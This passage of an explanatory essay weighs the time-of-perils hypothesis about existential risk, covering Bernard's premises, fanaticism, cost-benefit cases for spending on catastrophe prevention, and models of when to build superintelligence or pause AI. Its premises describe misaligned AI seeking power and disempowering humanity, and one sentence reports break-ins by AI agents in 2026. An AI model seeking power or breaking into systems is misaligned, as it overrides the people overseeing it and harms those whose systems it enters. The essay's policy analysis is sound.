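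Another reader thought the list hid most of the possibilities. The time-of-perils hypothesis is only part of the fourth history, because it also requires the danger to be short and the later risk to be very low. A world where risk stays high for fifty centuries and then falls to 1% also fits the fourth history, but it does not support the argument. The reader also asked what kind of process might produce the present danger. If risk follows a regular cycle, the long safe past suggests that the cycle is slow, so the dangerous phase should also be long. If risk drifts at random, it is as likely to rise as to fall. If it changes through rare, sudden jumps, another jump is unlikely soon, so the present level should last.

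The first reader admitted overlooking cycles and conceded that priors alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but would not go as far as Thorstad. That leaves a credence of 0.1% to 10%, far above one in a million.

Others in the discussion tried to defend the fourth history. One suggested that the swings in risk might get smaller over time. A critic answered that average risk must also fall, because risk could otherwise settle at a high level. Another participant thought that technology probably has an upper limit, so even a random drift should eventually stop. That is a better reason to expect the changes to end, but it leaves open when they will end and whether risk will then be low or high.

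If risk fell only to its old natural level of about 0.01% per century after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in risk would be worth between about 0.2v and 16v across the conceded range of credences. On these arguments alone, AI risk might deserve a great deal of attention, but calling its importance astronomical would require assuming that later centuries will be worth far more than this one.

Someone who thought a credence of 1 in 100,000 was badly mistaken offered Thorstad a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if he came to think the hypothesis more than 50% likely within ten years, and would otherwise collect $1. Someone whose credence is 1 in 100,000 should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of that change of mind, because a person who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. At that credence, Thorstad would have had an expected loss of at most 4 cents and a nearly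 certain gain of $1.

Another reader objected that Thorstad might change his mind because of the people around him and not because of new evidence. The person offering the bet replied that when tests aren't possible, a critic's change of mind after long reflection is among the better evidence available. However, the bet would have tested a credence that Thorstad had not claimed. He had used 1 in 100,000 as an example of what a defender might concede, and he was leaving AI aside.

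Thorstad uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for the habit of answering doubts about a bold claim by saying that its probability is surely not trivial. He thinks that people who assign such probabilities to implausible claims should give extensive arguments for them. His critics agree that arguments are needed, but some find his own confident claims implausible, such as his doubts that people will settle other star systems within two thousand years.

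### Bernard's eighteen premises

Another way to reach a credence is to list everything that would have to be true. Bernard did this in October 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. He broke down the case for the AI version of the hypothesis, and for the conclusion that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, into four broad claims, which he divided into 18 premises.

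| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically; they have strong incentives to use it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI is deployed and seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other dangers are serious but do not end humanity first |
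| Aligned AI will lower the risk and keep it very low | It can deal with the other dangers; it removes the threat from misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; bad actors never control it; no unforeseen danger defeats it |
| The long future will be large and good | Aligned AI produces a great deal of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter morally and their lives are not too bad; humanity does not meet aliens |
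| Morality makes that future overwhelmingly important | The value of different lives adds up; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones |

Bernard cautions that the premises do not form a strict logical argument, and that someone could reasonably think some of them are unnecessary. One reader pointed out, and Bernard agreed, that AI alone could create the perilous period, so other dangers need not be serious as long as they don't kill everyone first.

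In a footnote, he calculates the chance that all 18 premises are true, assuming all are necessary and independent. That chance would be 0.00038% if each premise had a 50% chance of being true, 0.56% at 75% each, and about 15% at 90% each. To reach 1%, each premise would need about a 77% chance.

Bernard tells readers not to take these numbers seriously, partly because his calculation may be an example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, especially if they forget to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Bernard notes, for example, that an AI able to prevent pandemics and wars could probably also stop a misaligned AI. If the premises within each of the four claims were either all true or all false, and each claim had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 6.25%,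 about 16,000 times higher than 0.00038%.

Some of the premises may make each other less likely, which would lower their joint probability. Bernard's first claim requires alignment to be much harder than misalignment, while his second requires an aligned AI to stay aligned indefinitely. The harder alignment is, the greater the present danger, but the smaller the chance of lasting protection. To meet the same-world requirement, alignment must be hard enough to make the present dangerous, yet permanently solvable.

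Bernard does not estimate how likely the whole case is, but he thinks it reasonable to give it a low credence. He says that anyone who justified work on existential risk solely by this version would at least have to be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. This does not apply to people with other reasons for the work, such as the possibility that the time of perils ends without AI, or not wanting to die in a catastrophe.

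His figure also covers more than the time-of-perils hypothesis. Only the first two claims, which account for 11 of the 18 premises, concern the level of risk. If each premise had a 77% chance of being true, the whole case would have a probability of about 1%, and those 11 premises together would have a probability of about 6%. The other premises concern the value of the future. Someone who thinks that factory farming will spread through space might accept the hypothesis and still not want to spend everything on extending the future.

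When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard said he was least sure that aligned AI would lower the risk, particularly that it could nearly eliminate the other dangers and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought the premise about unforeseen dangers was the least plausible of all, but said it was hard to assess by nature. His doubts concern the part of the hypothesis that near-term evidence cannot confirm.

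### Letting small probabilities decide

People can reasonably act on probabilities below 1%, as homeowners do when they insure against fires that will almost certainly never happen. Bernard worries about fanaticism, a more extreme tendency to accept gambles with tiny probabilities of success because the possible gain is so large.

Suppose someone can either save a million people for certain or take a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 people. The gamble saves ten billion people on average, so anyone who maximises expected value must take it, even though it will almost certainly fail and the million will die. Most people find this absurd. But it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong, because at each small step towards the gamble, it can look sensible to accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more people.

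The probability that matters here is the chance that a particular project saves the future, which is much smaller than a 1% credence in the hypothesis. If a project cuts this century's 20% risk by a millionth, there is an 80% chance of surviving a second perilous century, and the hypothesis has a credence of 1%, the project has about a 1 in 600 million chance of making the difference. If all the world's work on existential risk cuts the risk by a tenth, its combined chance is about 1 in 6,000. Under a rule of ignoring chances below one in a million, each donor would therefore give nothing even though their combined work would pass the threshold, which is a problem for the rule as much as for the donors.

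Bernard notes that decision theories which give more weight to risk, or which penalise small probabilities, are much less sensitive to unlikely but valuable futures. Thorstad doubts that such a theory could defeat the case for prioritising existential risk by itself. If someone thinks the best work on the long-term future is 10^15 times as valuable as the best alternative, a theory of risk would have to be very powerful to overcome that difference. He prefers to combine several doubts, each of which removes zeros from the 10^15. A credence of 1 in 100,000 in the hypothesis removes five, and he suggested that doubts about the hypothesis could remove between three and ten. Uncertainty about the right moral theory might remove another, and the chance that the future will be bad might remove one more.

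In December 2025, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied to Thorstad's *Three mistakes* in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that Thorstad's corrections remove only a few zeros from an enormous number. The blogger gives a 10% chance that near-total safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before humanity reaches it. Together, these make saving humanity today 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. But if there is even a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48. Lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would then save an expected 10^28 lives, or 10^26 after the hundredfold reduction.

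The blogger's hundredfold reduction has the right form, because it requires people to escape the danger and then reach safety in the same world. It is also mild, since someone who expects a long and dangerous period could make it much larger. The argument depends mainly on the 10^52 figure and on the willingness to act on a chance of 1 in 10^20. The blogger accepts this, and says Thorstad seems to grant fanaticism for the sake of argument.

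Bentham's Bulldog also replies to people who say that larger futures must be proportionally less likely. Anyone even slightly unsure of that rule must give some probability to its being false, and the enormous futures then dominate the average again. This is a strong point against the claim that expected value must stay modest, but it also shows how sensitive such averages are to small probabilities. The blogger adds that the number could be far greater than 10^52, and that the expected value of reducing existential risk may well be infinite.

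A reader of the post objected that if one choice has infinite expected value because it leaves some chance of an infinite future, so does every other choice, and expected value can't be used to choose between them. The same reader thought that in ordinary life, offers tend to become less credible as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason to expect this pattern to stop when the rewards become astronomical.

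It is also hard to know whether such a small effect is good or bad. A grant to a safety laboratory might lower the risk of extinction, but it might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. People can sometimes judge which effect is larger when both are sizeable, but at 1 in 10^20 they have almost no evidence. If even a slight lean towards "helpful" were enough because the stakes are so large, as a fanatic would say, then slight leans would also decide every other choice, including what to have for breakfast. Any action might change the far future by 1 part in 10^20.

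Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10% credence and thinks a project could cut the risk noticeably need not accept any of this, but they have to defend the 10%. Another of the post's readers observed that the case for work on existential risk had once seemed to need only dangerous technology and a large future population, but now also needs the same technology, handled well, to reduce every other danger to almost nothing. The reader expected this to put off many people, including donors, and particularly anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

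## What the hypothesis changes in decisions about AI

Donors, governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about AI without knowing whether the time-of-perils hypothesis is true. The hypothesis matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and global health, but much less to a government, which has strong reasons to act for the sake of people already alive.

### What follows for a pessimist who rejects it

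*High risk, low reward* ends with the consequences of thinking that existential risk is high and will stay high. One concerns longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing people can do today is to benefit the far future. Many longtermists cite reducing existential risk as their best example of this. If the future is probably short, that example is much weaker, and longtermists need another one.

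Thorstad also discusses consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results. Critics have long complained that it demands too much, since it might require people to give much of their savings to the poor. Longtermism seems to make the demand stranger, because people might have to neglect poverty and racial injustice for the sake of descendants who may never exist. Thorstad thinks pessimism removes this extra demand, because if humanity is unlikely to last, preventing catastrophe and saving for the distant future both do less good, and consequentialists can go back to helping people now.

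Pessimism also gives a reason to discount future benefits. Some opponents of longtermism say that benefits matter less simply because they come later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. Thorstad replies that a pessimist can discount the future just because it may not happen. A 20% risk per century amounts to a discount rate of only about 0.22% a year, but over 5,000 years it reduces the weight of a benefit to 1 part in 70,000. This argument works only for someone who is nearly certain that the hypothesis is false. If a pessimist gives even 1% credence to the risk dropping to 0.01% per century after two centuries, a benefit 5,000 years away keeps about 1 part in 160 of its weight.

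Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. In an article by Vanderbilt University, where he teaches, he asks for a moderate approach and suggests that some of the money that moved from global health to existential risk might do more good if it moved back. He also suggests that bias, privacy violations and disruption to jobs may matter more than speculative existential risks from AI. This last suggestion goes further than his paper, which sets aside the possibility that AI would end the danger.

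According to the same article, people who want more work on existential risk should stop arguing that the risk is already high, because the argument helps their opponents. This is good advice if the peril will last many centuries, but not if it will end within this one. It is also poor advice for persuading people who care only about those now alive, because for them doubling the risk doubles the value of reducing it.

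### The case from people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Shulman believes the time-of-perils hypothesis, but this argument does not depend on it.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to calculate a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. The average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

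They next consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved. At that figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth buying for their benefit alone.

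These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, and using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley argue that 0.1 points is a low bar, but they do not derive it from the proposed measures. Most of the package addresses other dangers, and at most $10 billion is for AI. The AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000, which is roughly a seven-hundredth of the AI risk they assume. This seems achievable, but nobody has shown that it is. Their figure for AI risk may also be too high for this purpose, because it is based on Ord's 10%, which covers any permanent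 loss of humanity's potential, including futures in which AI takes control and most people survive.

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones starts from the $10 million that US policymakers typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

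What people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. For each person, Jones's condition for the best level of spending is

s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing AI risk. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure. With a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

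His full model gives larger numbers. It assumes a 1% risk that arrives once, after ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. By his formula, this would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, but it is worthwhile because people in the model value their lives so highly. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases it is worth spending at least 1%. If the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact amount to spend.

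Even 1% of American GDP would be about $280 billion a year, seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

Jones calls the ten years before the risk arrives a "time of perils", but his result does not depend on existential risk in later centuries. If the same 1% risk returned every decade, someone with thirty years left to live would lose only one or two per cent of them on average, so protecting those years would be worth almost as much as if the risk came only once. People would also have to pay to reduce the risk again each decade. Because human lives are short, the long-run risk that matters so much in Thorstad's models hardly affects Jones's argument.

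Under this argument, a donor also faces a harder choice than a government. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide on average. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or about $2,000 per year of life if people have forty years left. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $400 per year of life, still four times Thorstad's $100 for the best global health charities. Particular projects within the package may be far better than the average, but a donor who can give anywhere in the world and counts only people alive now would need evidence that a project was unusually effective. For a donor who also counts future people, the time-of-perils hypothesis could raise the value of the package enough to close that gap.

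Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise longtermists to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could still persuade the public to pay for a few extras that do little for people now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

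### When delay lowers total risk

The hypothesis more directly affects decisions about when to build superintelligence. If aligned AI would end the other dangers, delaying it prolongs our exposure to them.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compares the existential risk that a year's delay in building superintelligence would remove with the risk it would add. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that figure by about one percentage point. He puts the risk from nuclear war, climate change and other continuing dangers at only about 0.003% a year. If those were the only other dangers, he says, humanity could wait a thousand years without much extra risk, though on his figures the wait would add about 3%.

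Future technologies such as engineered pathogens matter more. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% a century, or 0.08% a year. A year's delay would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. He guesses that safety research makes roughly steady progress, but if its returns diminish, waiting would eventually stop being worthwhile. His analysis also assumes, by definition, that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks, which critics of the AI version of the hypothesis dispute.

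The same reasoning gives a simple formula. Let b be the yearly risk from sources other than AI, T the number of years of delay, and a the risk from AI when people finally build it. If aligned AI ends all the other dangers as soon as it arrives, total existential risk is

1 − (1 − b)^T (1 − a)

Suppose the AI risk is 10% now and would be 8% after ten more years of work. Building now means a total risk of 10%. Waiting ten years lowers the total unless b, the yearly risk from dangers other than AI, is more than about 0.22%, or 20% a century. Ord's figures imply that b is about 0.07% if one subtracts AI from his total, and about 0.09% if one adds up his separate estimates for the other dangers. At 0.09%, the ten-year delay reduces total risk from 10% to 8.8%, and it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the AI risk only to 9.1%.

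The formula changes if AI does not end the other dangers, because people then face those dangers whether or not they wait. The table gives the total risk over the next hundred years in both cases.

| Yearly risk from other sources | AI ends it, build now | AI ends it, wait ten years | AI leaves it unchanged, build now | AI leaves it unchanged, wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 10% | 8.8% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
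| 0.22% | 10% | 10% | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 45.5% | 44.3% |

If AI leaves the other dangers unchanged, waiting reduces risk in every row. Someone who rejects the AI version of the hypothesis therefore has less reason to hurry than someone who accepts it. If AI removed half of the other risk, the break-even level would double, to about 0.44% a year. If AI made the other dangers worse, for instance by helping people design weapons, the case for delay would be stronger than if it left them unchanged.

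If AI does end the other dangers, the formula also shows how long to wait. In the example, AI risk falls by about 2.2% of its current level each year. If it kept falling at that rate, and other risk stayed at 0.09% a year, total risk would be lowest after about 42 years, when AI risk had fallen to 3.9%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works in much the same way, and he was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also warns that selfish people who want to live longer should accept larger risks, so teaching them safety techniques might only encourage them to build AI sooner.

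The weakest assumption is that *b* stays the same during the delay. Existing AI might help terrorists make pathogens, which would raise *b* while the world waited for more capable AI to protect it. McAleese adds that computers would keep getting cheaper, so after a long delay many groups might be able to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff, which would raise *a*. For both reasons, he prefers to slow all dangerous technologies together while speeding up work on safety. Using Ord's figures, *b* would have to more than double before a ten-year delay did harm, and a doubling is easy to imagine if AI gives many people access to biological weapons.

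### When the aim is to save people alive now

Bostrom gives very different advice on timing because he counts only the interests of existing people. In his models, they have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 more years of life. That is almost thirty times the 0.09% in the example, so in these models waiting is much worse for them than for humanity as a whole.

In the simplest of his timing models, waiting is worthwhile only if the AI risk is above

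(m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + r)

where m_0 is the yearly death rate he assumes before the launch, m_1 the rate after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the AI risk. Bostrom uses 1/40 for m_0 and 1/1,400 for m_1. With r at 2.2%, as in the example, the threshold is about 51%. At a 10% risk, people should launch at once and could expect 1,260 more years of life on average. If they waited ten years for the risk to fall to 8%, the average would be about 1,010 years, because in the model 22% of them would die first.

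Safety work could therefore justify a 42-year wait if the goal is to minimise existential risk, but might not justify any wait if the goal is for existing people to live as long as possible. Even McAleese's 50% risk, falling by a percentage point a year, would not justify waiting in this model.

The case for launching AI quickly depends more on AI lengthening lives than on the time-of-perils hypothesis. Even if existential risk stayed at 20% a century after the launch, survivors could expect to live about 340 more years, and launching at once would still be better than waiting ten years. If AI did nothing to lengthen lives, waiting would be slightly better.

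Bostrom also argues that people who discount later years of life, or who are averse to risking the years they have, should favour a later launch. People who expect life after AI to be much better should usually favour an earlier one. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

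His more detailed model separates the time before the system can be built from the time after. Before then, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also models safety tests, which let people launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, but these help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

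Some readers took the paper as an argument for rushing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, groups it with a recent paper by Amodei as a defence of accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion, another critic expected people to quote the paper's slogans without its qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not argue for the existing-people view as the whole truth, but thought it might form part of a more complex one. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, the question that matters most to defenders of the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he left it out of the paper for later work that he said might never get done.

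### Proposals to slow the frontier

Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

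Amodei's request for "an extra year or two" suggests that he expects a short critical period, which fits his comparison of the present to adolescence. In Bostrom's model, so little time might be enough because most of the safety gains would come soon after researchers could study the real system. But neither Amodei nor Bostrom needs the full time-of-perils hypothesis to defend a short pause. An extra year that made one dangerous system safer would be worth having for the sake of people alive now, whatever the risk in later centuries.

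The hypothesis matters more to the claim that a pause of a year or two would be enough. Ten successive AI systems, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, would leave humanity a 34.9% chance of survival. If a pause cuts the risk from the first system to 8% and does nothing for the rest, the chance rises only to 35.6%. If the pause produces methods that cut the risk from every system to 8%, it rises to 43.4%. When each new system brings new danger, a pause is valuable mainly for the lessons people can apply to later systems.

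This favours outside evaluators over a single delay, because they could examine each new system and their work would be useful whether the danger came once or many times. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give companies a reason to accept evaluators now. Coordinating on pace would also remain useful, but companies would have to keep it up as long as new systems were dangerous, which is much harder than agreeing to one pause.

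A company could also slow down alone by using up its lead over its rivals. Bostrom worries least about this kind of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, and a company can use it only once. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military and so push AI towards weapons. An international ban could cover the military too if inspectors enforced it, but it might become permanent, and its enforcement system might turn oppressive. More modestly, he suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

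The hypothesis matters most for decisions about a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If people never built it and the risk from other dangers stayed at 0.09% a year, humanity would last about eleven centuries on average. If superintelligence would not end those dangers, building it would only add to the risk, and a permanent ban would be safer.

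But if aligned AI would lower the risk to 0.01% per century, humanity could expect about 10,000 more centuries after a successful launch. Even a 10% chance of success would be worth about 1,000 centuries, far more than the eleven centuries. For someone who counts future generations, the AI version of the hypothesis is therefore a strong argument for eventually building superintelligence. It is a much weaker argument for building it soon, since at a risk of 0.09% a year, waiting fifty years would reduce the value of that future by only about 4.4%.
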